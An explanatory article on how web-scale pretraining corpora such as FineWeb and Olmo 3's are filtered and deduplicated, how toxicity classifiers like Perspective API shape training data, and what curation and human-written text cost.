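# How pretraining datasets are built from the public internet, what they cost, and how filtering shapes model outputs

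## How training text determines what a language model writes

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from a corpus, or pretraining dataset, which is a very large body of text that its developers assemble before training. Most of that text comes from the public web, much of it through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied public web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. The archive itself is also called Common Crawl. The crawled text includes menus, spam, duplicates and abuse as well as useful text, so developers filter it before training, and their choice of filter affects what the model writes.

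In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in its corpus. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word on average. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant and discourages harmful answers. To measure what one part of the corpus contributes, researchers run ablations, in which they train otherwise identical models with only that part changed.

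### Next-token prediction and its loss

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\left(\log\frac{1}{p_1} + \log\frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{p_T}\right)$$

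where $p_t$ is the probability that the model, given everything before position $t$, assigned to the token that really stands there. The same average, in other notation, appears in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics paper that borrows the method. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one at 0.01 costs 4.61.

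Averaged over many texts, the loss splits into two parts. Write $P$ for the true distribution of the text on which someone tests the model, and $Q$ for the model's distribution. Then

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(P)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself. Human writers can continue from any point in many ways, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) treats this unpredictability as a lower limit on any model's loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$.

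The training text is fixed, so its entropy is constant, and lowering the loss is equivalent to lowering the model's KL divergence from the corpus. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this as a formal proposition. The best possible model has a KL divergence of zero. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states that the unique minimiser of the loss gives each next word exactly the conditional probability it has in the corpus.

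The same split applies when the test text and the training text differ. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, consider an idealised model with unlimited capacity, which would match its training text perfectly. Its loss on a different text equals the entropy of that text plus the KL divergence between that text and the training text. Filtering the training text changes the KL divergence, which can grow or shrink depending on the test text.

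### A worked example

Suppose "The referee is" occurs 100 times in a corpus, followed by "fair" 60 times, "blind" 30 times and an insult 10 times. A developer then deletes the 10 lines with the insult and trains a second model.

| Next word | Count | Probability before deletion | Probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 60 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| blind | 30 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| an insult | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

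The first model's loss on this word is 0.90 nats, which is the entropy of the word's distribution in the hundred lines. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 nats, and the extra 0.20 is its KL divergence from that distribution. After the deletion, 60 of the remaining 90 lines have "fair" and 30 have "blind", so those two words split the insult's share two to one. The second model has seen no insults in these lines, but it hasn't been trained to avoid them.

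On the original hundred lines, the second model would in theory have an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to something that happens. Real networks never output exactly zero. If the second model assigns the insult a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on the original lines is 1.26 nats, compared with 0.90 for the first model. On the ninety clean lines, the second model does better, with a loss of 0.64 nats compared with 0.74. Whether filtering makes a model better or worse at prediction therefore depends on the test text.

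### Where the principle is looser

The guarantee in Saunshi and colleagues covers only contexts that occur in the corpus, and even there they treat it as an ideal, because real training has limited data, finite models and imperfect optimisation. Nearly every prompt a user types is new, so the model has to generalise from similar contexts. If the corpus contains the insult after "The umpire is" and "The linesman is", the model may well produce it after "The referee is" too, even with no such line in the corpus. A filter that misses the lines about umpires will therefore not achieve the theoretical zero in the table.

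Post-training further weakens the link between training text and output. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. The two rates nearly always matched for base models that answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the rates still largely matched after fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but not after training on preferences between answers. The questions covered trivia and mathematics, so the experiments do not measure abusive output. But the explanation applies more generally. Models match frequencies as a consequence of the pretraining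 loss, and later training with a different objective is not guaranteed to preserve this. Claims about how training text affects output are therefore safest for base models, although most people only use post-trained ones.

### What "toxic" and "low-quality" mean

"Toxic" and "high-quality" have narrower meanings in this research than in ordinary speech. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) counts a document as toxic or high-quality if an automated classifier labels it that way, and acknowledges that it has no ground truth for either.

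To filter for quality, developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of trusted text, such as Wikipedia or books, from ordinary crawled pages. The classifier scores every page by how closely it resembles the trusted text, and developers keep the top fraction. The lowest-scoring pages are treated as low quality. Many of them are badly formatted or lack content, but a good page in an unusual style can also score low.

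Toxicity scores usually come from the Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. It gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how the original training labels were made. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. A neural network then learned to predict the labels from the words. The score therefore estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so obvious swearing can score higher than a veiled threat.

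Perspective's errors are well documented, partly because Jigsaw published some of them itself. In its early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" was rated toxic. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already audited the raters' labels for accuracy, but a second audit found that most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and reports more errors. Perspective over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and it misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It gives German text higher scores than comparable text in other languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. That gap is less surprising given that the 38 million training records behind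 a later version are heavily weighted towards English, as *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports. The service also read only the first 501 characters of each input, so the score for a whole web page reflected only its opening.

People also disagree about which comments are toxic, and a single score averages out their differences. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+ as for those who did not, with other factors held constant.

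These errors directly affect training data. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining text and 61 that used it to help grade language models. When Perspective does both, the grading doesn't penalize the wrongful removal of a dialect, because Perspective makes the same error when it grades. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements.

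### RealToxicityPrompts

In *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how readily the base models of the day wrote toxic text, using a protocol that many later studies copied. They took 100,000 sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens long, as a prompt. Roughly 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic, and 77,000 counted as harmless. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens.

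| Model | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, toxic prompt | Same, harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL-WIKI | 0.82 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so a value of 0.50 does not mean that half of all outputs are toxic. If every continuation carried the same risk, 0.50 would correspond to a little under 3 toxic continuations in 100. That is still a lot for a product with millions of users, and the prompts look innocent. Many of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or broke off at a phrase such as "full of". A base model continues text with what tends to come next, and on the web "full of" is often followed by a crude word.

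Without a prompt, each model produced text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts. GPT-1 did so soonest, which Gehman and colleagues link to the high toxicity of the books it was trained on. CTRL-WIKI was the least toxic. Their paper at one point describes it as trained on Wikipedia alone, but it is the ordinary CTRL model with a tag at the start of the input that steers it toward Wikipedia-style text. Its results therefore show how context affects a model trained on the wider web, and its prompted results are not evidence that a clean corpus doesn't help.

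The researchers then scored the training text. About 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText scored 0.5 or above, compared with 4.3% in WebText, the private corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude links from offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had been linked from r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined.

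These percentages are accurate enough to compare the toxicity of two collections of text, but not to give an absolute rate for either. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw had normalised the scores on a reference set in which half the comments were toxic. A text with a 50% chance of being toxic in that set would have only about a 2% chance in a collection where 2% of texts are toxic, other things being equal. When three members of Gehman's team judged 100 web documents by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of them, but on only 80% of a sample written by GPT-2.

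Even comparisons need scores from the same date, because Jigsaw retrained the system, sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023, and the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the unchanged outputs of 37 models on a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

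The 2020 study also includes a small direct test of whether training text determines output. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web documents and, separately, on toxic ones. On harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.48 to 0.23 with the non-toxic text and rose to 0.77 with the toxic text. Both changes are in the direction the loss formula predicts. Blocking a list of swearwords, without further training, lowered the chance only to 0.43. Even 0.23 is well above zero, because brief training on non-toxic text did not undo what GPT-2 had already learned from roughly 340,000 toxic documents.

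## FineWeb and the steps from web crawl to training corpus

FineWeb is an English pretraining corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released it in 2024, along with the processing code and the small models its researchers trained to test each step. Developers of commercial models publish much less, so FineWeb offers an unusually clear view of how web pages get into a training corpus or are excluded from it.

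Hugging Face built FineWeb from 96 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl took between 2013 and 2024. The April 2024 snapshot alone holds 2.7 billion pages and 386 TiB of uncompressed HTML, according to Hugging Face's web report *FineWeb*. Each page goes through seven steps.

| Step | What it removes | What the ablations found |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Pages on known adult sites | No separate test |
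| Text extraction | HTML code, menus, footers | Clear gain over Common Crawl's ready-made text |
| Language detection | Pages that don't look English | No separate test |
| Length and repetition rules | Very short, garbled or repetitive pages | Clear gain, together with the blocklist and language detection; 36 trillion tokens left |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies within the same snapshot | Gain; 20 trillion tokens left |
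| Further line rules | Lists, menus and boilerplate that got through | Gain; 15 trillion tokens left |
| Masking | Email and IP addresses | No test |

The *FineWeb Datasheet* lists near-duplicate removal after the additional line rules, but the main paper lists it before them. The token counts in the table follow the paper.

### The ablation method

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, judged each step by training models with and without it. For every version of the data, they trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on a different random sample and from different random starting weights, and averaged the scores. They trained each model on about 28 billion tokens to test filters, and on 350 billion for some deduplication tests and for checks of the steps' combined effect. Each test started from the pipeline produced by the previous steps.

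The scores came from eight sets of questions on everyday reasoning, school science and general knowledge. Penedo and colleagues chose sets on which a small model beats guessing, improves steadily during training and scores similarly when trained on different samples of the same data. Harder tests would have been useless because every small model would have scored at chance.

In FineWeb, "better" text therefore means text that raises a small base model's average score on these questions. The eight sets don't measure abusive output, and the models had no post-training. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, and tests closer to how people use models, might give more reliable guidance.

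### From address to plain text

The first filter checks only a page's address and drops the page if the site is on a blocklist of adult sites that a university in Toulouse maintains. This takes almost no compute and removes very little. While building a rival pipeline at the company BluBridge, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026, *FLUX*) applied the same list to a sample of a 2025 snapshot and lost well under 1% of the tokens.

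A filter based on web addresses can't catch an abusive comment on an ordinary news site or forum. OpenAI's blocklist for WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, had the same weakness. FineWeb has no filter that scores text for toxicity, and the *FineWeb Datasheet* acknowledges that a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain.

Next, software has to extract the text from the HTML. Common Crawl supplies a text-only version of every snapshot, but that version keeps many menus and footers. The FineWeb researchers instead ran Trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to extract only the main content, on the raw pages. Hugging Face reports that for one 2019 snapshot, the text-only version came to 254 billion tokens after filtering and deduplication, compared with 200 billion from Trafilatura. A model trained on the larger version did much worse, and much of the extra text was menus,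 footers and other boilerplate.

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) found the same in a later test, reported in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on text from four sources. Models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text had an average score of 40.6%, while those trained on text from three extraction programs averaged between 44.0% and 44.7%. This suggests that extracting text from the raw pages adds about four points and that the choice of program matters much less. The choice mattered more in the FLUX experiments, where Trafilatura beat two faster programs by about two points but extracted only 35.5 billion English tokens from the same files, compared with about 54 billion for the faster programs.

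### Language, length and repetition

A small classifier called fastText then estimates which language a page is in, and FineWeb keeps the page if the score for English is at least 0.65. This step removes the most text. With the same classifier and threshold, Gowtham and colleagues removed about two thirds of the pages and 81% of the tokens in their FLUX sample. The share of tokens is probably higher because the tokenizer, which OpenAI made mainly for English, splits many other scripts into more pieces. Pages that mix languages may be kept or removed. In one of their examples, a page with 400 bytes of English and 600 of French scores 0.70 and is kept.

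The English pages must then pass heuristic filters that DeepMind developed for MassiveText, the corpus behind its 2021 model Gopher. A page must have 50 to 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of its words must contain a letter, and it must include at least two very common words, such as "the" or "of". A page also fails if more than 30% of its lines repeat other lines, or if a single two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters. In the FLUX sample, the length and wording rules removed about 7% of the English tokens, and the repetition rules removed about 24%.

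Penedo and colleagues found that the blocklist, the language threshold and these rules together clearly improved their models. They didn't test the three separately, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The traditional rules also discard useful pages. When Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) were building *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, they ran these rules on 39.1 billion English pages, with exact copies already removed, and only 32.6% survived. The letter rule, meant to catch garbled text, also removes pages full of formulas. When the researchers dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted mathematics, science and code altogether, 87.3% survived. Many of the extra pages were probably poor, since the next, model-based filter removed about a third of what was left. But mathematics pages that the standard rules delete never reach a more discerning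 filter. The FineWeb researchers warn that their corpus probably contains little code and advise users to add some from elsewhere.

### MinHash

The web contains many copies of the same text, including mirror sites, reprinted articles, and single pages that a crawler reaches through several links. Exact copies are easy to find, but a reprint usually has a different header, menu or date. Comparing billions of pages word by word would take too long, so FineWeb uses MinHash, a method the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997. MinHash reduces each page to a short list of numbers that is likely to match the list of a similar page.

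The software first breaks a page into every run of five consecutive words. The similarity $s$ of two pages $A$ and $B$ is the number of runs that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two sites reprint an article that contains 500 different runs, and each adds 50 runs of its own. The pages share 500 of 600 runs, so $s$ is 0.83. A single changed word can alter up to five runs, so the measure is fairly strict.

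A hash function then turns every run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same words. The software keeps only the smallest number on each page, the minhash. Two pages have the same minhash exactly when the run with the smallest number across the two pages occurs on both. Each distinct run is equally likely to have the smallest number, and a fraction $s$ of them occur on both pages, so the minhashes match with probability $s$.

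One minhash is a crude test, because pages with a similarity of 0.5 would match half the time. FineWeb uses 112 hash functions and sorts the resulting 112 minhashes into 14 buckets of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. The probability that all 8 agree in a given bucket is $s^8$, so the probability that the bucket fails is $1-s^8$, and the probability that all 14 fail is $(1-s^8)^{14}$. That gives

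$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

For $s = 0.5$, $s^8$ is 0.0039 and $(1 - 0.0039)^{14}$ is 0.947, so the chance of a match is 5%. The chance rises to 77% for $s = 0.75$, where $s^8$ is 0.100, and to 99% for $s = 0.85$, where $s^8$ is 0.272. The reprinted article, at $s = 0.83$, has a chance of nearly 98%.

The number and size of the buckets determine how sharply the probability of flagging two documents as duplicates rises with their similarity. FineWeb was modeled on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus whose deduplication used 450 buckets of 20 hashes each.

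| Similarity of two pages | Match in FineWeb (14 buckets of 8) | Match in RefinedWeb (450 buckets of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.85 | 99% | almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's setting separates similar from dissimilar pages better than FineWeb's, but it needs 9,000 hashes per page, about 80 times as many. Penedo and colleagues chose the less precise setting for FineWeb to save computing and storage.

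This imprecision could matter for pages built from a template. A product page may be half identical to many others. Each such pair has a 5% chance of matching, so with twenty such pages, the chance of at least one match would be about two in three if the matches were independent. The software also chains matches together. If A matches C and B matches C, all three go into one cluster even when A and B don't match, and the software keeps only one page from the cluster, picked at random.

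### Deduplicating snapshots separately or together

The FineWeb researchers assumed that more deduplication would always help, so they deduplicated all the snapshots together. They began with the newest and worked backwards, removing every page that matched one they had already kept. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored barely higher than one trained on the text before deduplication, and far lower than one trained on RefinedWeb.

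To find out what had gone wrong, the FineWeb researchers took a snapshot from late 2013 and trained one model on text that deduplication had kept and another on text it had removed. The kept text came to about 31 billion tokens. The removed text came to 460 billion, or 171 billion after they deduplicated it on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the researchers read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text in the kept text.

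The likely explanation is that good pages tend to stay online, so Common Crawl copies them repeatedly. Suppose a useful reference page appears in 50 snapshots and a spam page in only one. Deduplicating all the snapshots together leaves one copy of each. A model trained to minimise loss learns the frequencies in its corpus, so deduplication makes the spam page 50 times more influential relative to the reference page.

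Deduplicating each snapshot separately keeps all 50 copies, because each is in a different snapshot. It still removes the huge clusters of duplicates found in every crawl, some with hundreds of thousands of copies. Penedo and colleagues suspect that removing those clusters provides most of the benefit of deduplication, and that removing pages with fewer than about a hundred copies does harm. Separate deduplication left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb.

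The FineWeb team then tried four gentler ways of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each repeated line. These methods removed between 71.5% and 85% of the remaining tokens, and each made the models worse.

This evidence is limited because the test models trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the text, and so saw few of the repeats. In a simulation of an extreme case, with 100 identical snapshots, almost every document in a sample of 1 billion tokens was unique, and most documents in a sample of 1 trillion appeared up to 8 times, although every document occurs 100 times in the full set. A model trained on all of FineWeb could see a long-lived page dozens of times, and the ablations can't show whether that would hurt it. They do show that removing copies across all snapshots, with no other correction, shifts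 the mixture towards junk.

### Further line rules and masking

The researchers also used the failed version as a large sample of bad text to compare with the better text from the same 2013 snapshot. They computed more than fifty statistics for both, such as average line length, and looked for those that differed most. This produced 16 candidate filtering rules, which they tested one at a time.

The researchers kept three rules for the pipeline, which remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The researchers also used most of the rules from C4, an older Google corpus, but left out its punctuation rule because it alone would have removed around 30% of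 the tokens.

The sixteen candidate rules led to average scores between 42.0% and 42.9%, and neighbouring scores often differ by a few hundredths of a point, too little to rank the rules with confidence. The amount of text they removed varied much more, but removing more didn't reliably produce a better model. A rule against repeated short phrases deleted 57% of the tokens and led to a score of 42.58%, the same score as a rule on short lines that deleted less than 4%.

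Before releasing the corpus, the researchers replaced email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. The software finds these by their pattern. Names and medical histories are much harder to find this way, and they remain in the text.

### Olmo 3 and the number of pages that survive

The counts for Olmo 3 show what share of the crawl survives, unlike FineWeb's published totals, which are in tokens and begin only after the first filters. Olmo 3 is a fully open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 crawl snapshots that run to the end of 2024.

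| Stage | Documents left, in billions |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 |
| After heuristic filters, including language detection | 38.7 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies with MinHash | 9.8 |
| After removal of passages repeated across pages | 9.7 |

About one document in 26 remained. The web part of the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion documents, or 1.2% of the raw crawl. Most of the removed pages were duplicates or not in English. Li and colleagues instead removed exact copies at the start, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, a cut of more than three quarters.

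For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies across all 104 snapshots at once, a step that resembles the FineWeb researchers' earlier mistake. They cited earlier work in which pages with more copies tended to be of higher quality, but deliberately gave up that signal. After deduplication, they scored every page with a quality classifier and repeated the best ones in the training mix. Pages therefore get extra weight in Olmo 3 because a classifier rated them highly, rather than because crawlers kept finding them, as in FineWeb. The two approaches haven't been compared directly with everything else held equal.

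Olmo 3's pipeline also uses more computation than FineWeb's to make some checks more careful. After MinHash groups pages into a cluster, the software computes their actual similarity so that it doesn't remove pages that matched by chance. For the scientific PDFs that make up 14% of the training mix, a language model checks the first page of each document for personal information. The pipeline keeps a conference paper that lists its authors' names and employers but removes a bank statement with the same details. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs. It required running a language model on about 156 million documents, whereas FineWeb needs only a pattern search.

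### Machine-written pages in recent snapshots

Snapshots differ in quality even after identical processing. The FineWeb researchers trained two models on each of the 96 snapshots, and some led to far lower scores than others. They checked whether the most common sites had changed and whether test questions had leaked into the text, but found no conclusive explanation. Models trained on the most recent snapshots scored well, so the researchers wondered whether text written by chatbots was helping.

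No reliable detector for machine-written text exists, so Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant in snapshots up to early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concludes only that machine-written text doesn't seem to do drastic harm at this scale, and leaves open its effect in a much larger training run.

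The count shows a trend but can't measure the share of chatbot text in a snapshot, because people also write "delve" and most chatbot text contains none of the phrases on the list. The series ends in spring 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it on later snapshots. A repeat would need a new list, since newer models use different phrases.

### Storage and processor time

Common Crawl's archive is free, but developers still have to transfer and store it. Each snapshot contains 200 to 400 TiB of text, so the 96 snapshots used for FineWeb total roughly 19,000 to 38,000 TiB before compression. The finished corpus is 44 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks.

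The filters run on ordinary processors. Gowtham and colleagues timed FineWeb's pipeline, their own pipeline, FLUX, and the pipeline behind DCLM, another open corpus, on the same 10,000 crawl files and the same 32-processor machine.

| Pipeline | Extracted text | Processor-hours for filtering | Processor-hours per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.60 TB | 181 | 301 |
| DCLM | 1.20 TB | 356 | 296 |
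| FLUX | 1.03 TB | 48.5 | 47 |

FLUX's makers advertise that it is 6.4 times as fast as FineWeb per terabyte. Per crawl file, which is what a developer pays for, it is only 3.7 times as fast, because Trafilatura passes much less text to FineWeb's filters. Gowtham and colleagues are comparing their own product with its competitors.

The table leaves out extraction, which takes more processor time than the filters. In the same paper, Trafilatura took 47 hours to process 10,000 files, compared with 6.6 hours for the program that DCLM uses and 4.3 for FLUX's. If those are hours on the whole machine, Trafilatura used about 1,500 processor-hours, eight times as many as FineWeb's filters. Hugging Face also calls extraction one of its most expensive steps and suggests that teams with smaller budgets could reasonably settle for Common Crawl's ready-made text.

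FineWeb's pipeline produced 24.5 billion tokens from the 10,000 files, and the full corpus is about 600 times as large. Scaling up these timings gives a rough estimate of 110,000 processor-hours for filtering and 900,000 for extraction, or about a million in total on recent hardware, not counting deduplication.

### GPU time

The rest of the bill is for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run neural networks. The usual unit is an hour on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Every row of the table uses the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, $2 an hour.

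| Work | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring all of FineWeb with a classifier | 6,000 | $12,000 |
| FineWeb's 192 models that compare snapshots | over 60,000 | over $120,000 |
| FineWeb's 70 or more ablation models | 80,000 | $160,000 |
| Generating the synthetic corpus SYNTH | 6,145 | $12,000 |
| All work on SYNTH, including experiments and model training | 16,044 | $32,000 |
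| Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think | about 1,380,000 | $2.75 million |

Selecting FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages, took 6,000 hours. The time needed depends heavily on the type of classifier. In the FLUX experiments, fastText scored 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes, while a neural network with 110 million parameters took 21.5 hours.

Most of FineWeb's GPU time went into finding out which rules to use. Penedo and colleagues estimate that their ablation models, which they number at "over 70", took 80,000 GPU hours. Hugging Face gives more than 60,000 hours for the 192 models that compared snapshots. The first estimate very probably excludes those 192 models, which would bring the total to at least 140,000 hours. Each snapshot model took a little over 300 hours to train on 27 billion tokens. At that rate, a single deduplication test with 350 billion tokens would take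 about 4,000 hours.

Smaller test models are much cheaper to train. To choose the proportions of its data sources, the Olmo 3 team trained many models with only 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each. Each run took about a five-hundredth of the computation of a FineWeb filter test. Models that small can't answer most exam questions, so the team measured the probability they assigned to the correct answers instead of counting how many they got right.

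Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 1,024 H100s about 56 days, including post-training. The known GPU time spent on FineWeb is about a tenth of that, which would be a substantial addition for a developer who trains only one model. But other developers can reuse FineWeb's rules without repeating the work of finding them, and anyone can download the corpus and pretrain on it without using GPU time to prepare the data.

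### Writing a corpus with a model

A developer can also avoid the crawl and have a language model write the training text. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper led by the French company PleIAs, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens made this way. Models wrote questions, answers and reasoning based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The paper reports that the final corpus took 6,145 H100 hours, or 77 per billion tokens.

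Writing 15 trillion tokens at that rate would take about 1.15 million hours, more than four fifths of the time it took to train Olmo 3. Generated text therefore takes a lot of compute per token, and it can only compete if a model needs much less of it. Some results suggest that a model does. A SYNTH model with about 600 million parameters, trained on 158 billion tokens, or roughly two passes through the corpus, came within about five points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests. The Chinese company Alibaba had trained Qwen3-0.6B, which is similar in size, on about 36 trillion tokens. The SYNTH model scored well below it on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as one would expect from its narrow sources.

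The GPU-hours also exclude the training of other developers' models used to build SYNTH. Its makers called Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 81,000 times for example texts, then used those texts to adapt Gemma 3, another Google model, which wrote much of the corpus. Google had already paid to train both models. So a fully synthetic corpus still depends on earlier models trained on large collections of human writing.

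### Costs that laboratories do not publish

All of these figures come from groups that chose to publish them. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", and the companies behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and Mixtral didn't release the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know what those cost. Meta has said it used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3, but it hasn't released the classifiers or disclosed how many hours it spent on them.

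The number of failed experiments is probably the largest unknown. FineWeb's researchers tested sixteen filtering rules and kept three, and they discarded a version of the whole corpus. A company that trains much larger models has reason to run larger tests, and its published training cost, if there is one, usually covers only the final run. The Chinese company DeepSeek calculated its figure of $5.576 million for its V3 model by converting GPU-hours to dollars at market rates. Even the total for Olmo 3 excludes the smaller models the team used to work out its recipe.

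Salaries, human raters and payments for licensed text are also missing. Payments to the people who wrote the pages are missing because Common Crawl copies the pages without paying for them.

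## Who wrote the text, who pays, and the dispute over Common Crawl

People wrote most of the text in a corpus such as FineWeb, and AI developers have paid very few of them. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to hire people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Both assumptions keep the estimate low. Writing 30 words a minute leaves almost no time to think, research or edit, and Kandpal and Raffel note that they would have finished their own paper in about two hours at that speed.

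At these rates, an hour's work produces 1,800 words, and a thousand words cost $2.14. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. Writing them would take about 6 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 3 million people, and would cost about $24 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel found that for all 64 models, the text would have cost more than the training, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much. The figure was about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. They based training costs on hardware, energy and, for a few models, salaries.

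As a check, they applied the method to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The estimated cost of its 40 million words was $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million, nearly 400 times as much, on the 15th edition, excluding printing. The method therefore greatly underestimates the cost of carefully researched text.

The estimate is also biased upward, because it counts every copy of a page that only had to be written once. When FineWeb's makers removed copies across all snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained. Writing those would cost about $6.4 billion at the same rates, still more than a thousand times DeepSeek's published training cost for V3.

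### Is replacement cost a fair price?

Replacement cost is the cost of making something again, which can be far from what anyone would pay for it. At the *Britannica*'s 80 cents a word, FineWeb would cost $9 trillion. At that price, developers would instead train on less text, repeat it more often or generate some of it with a model. Kandpal and Raffel themselves cite an experiment in which repeating the same data four times did little harm.

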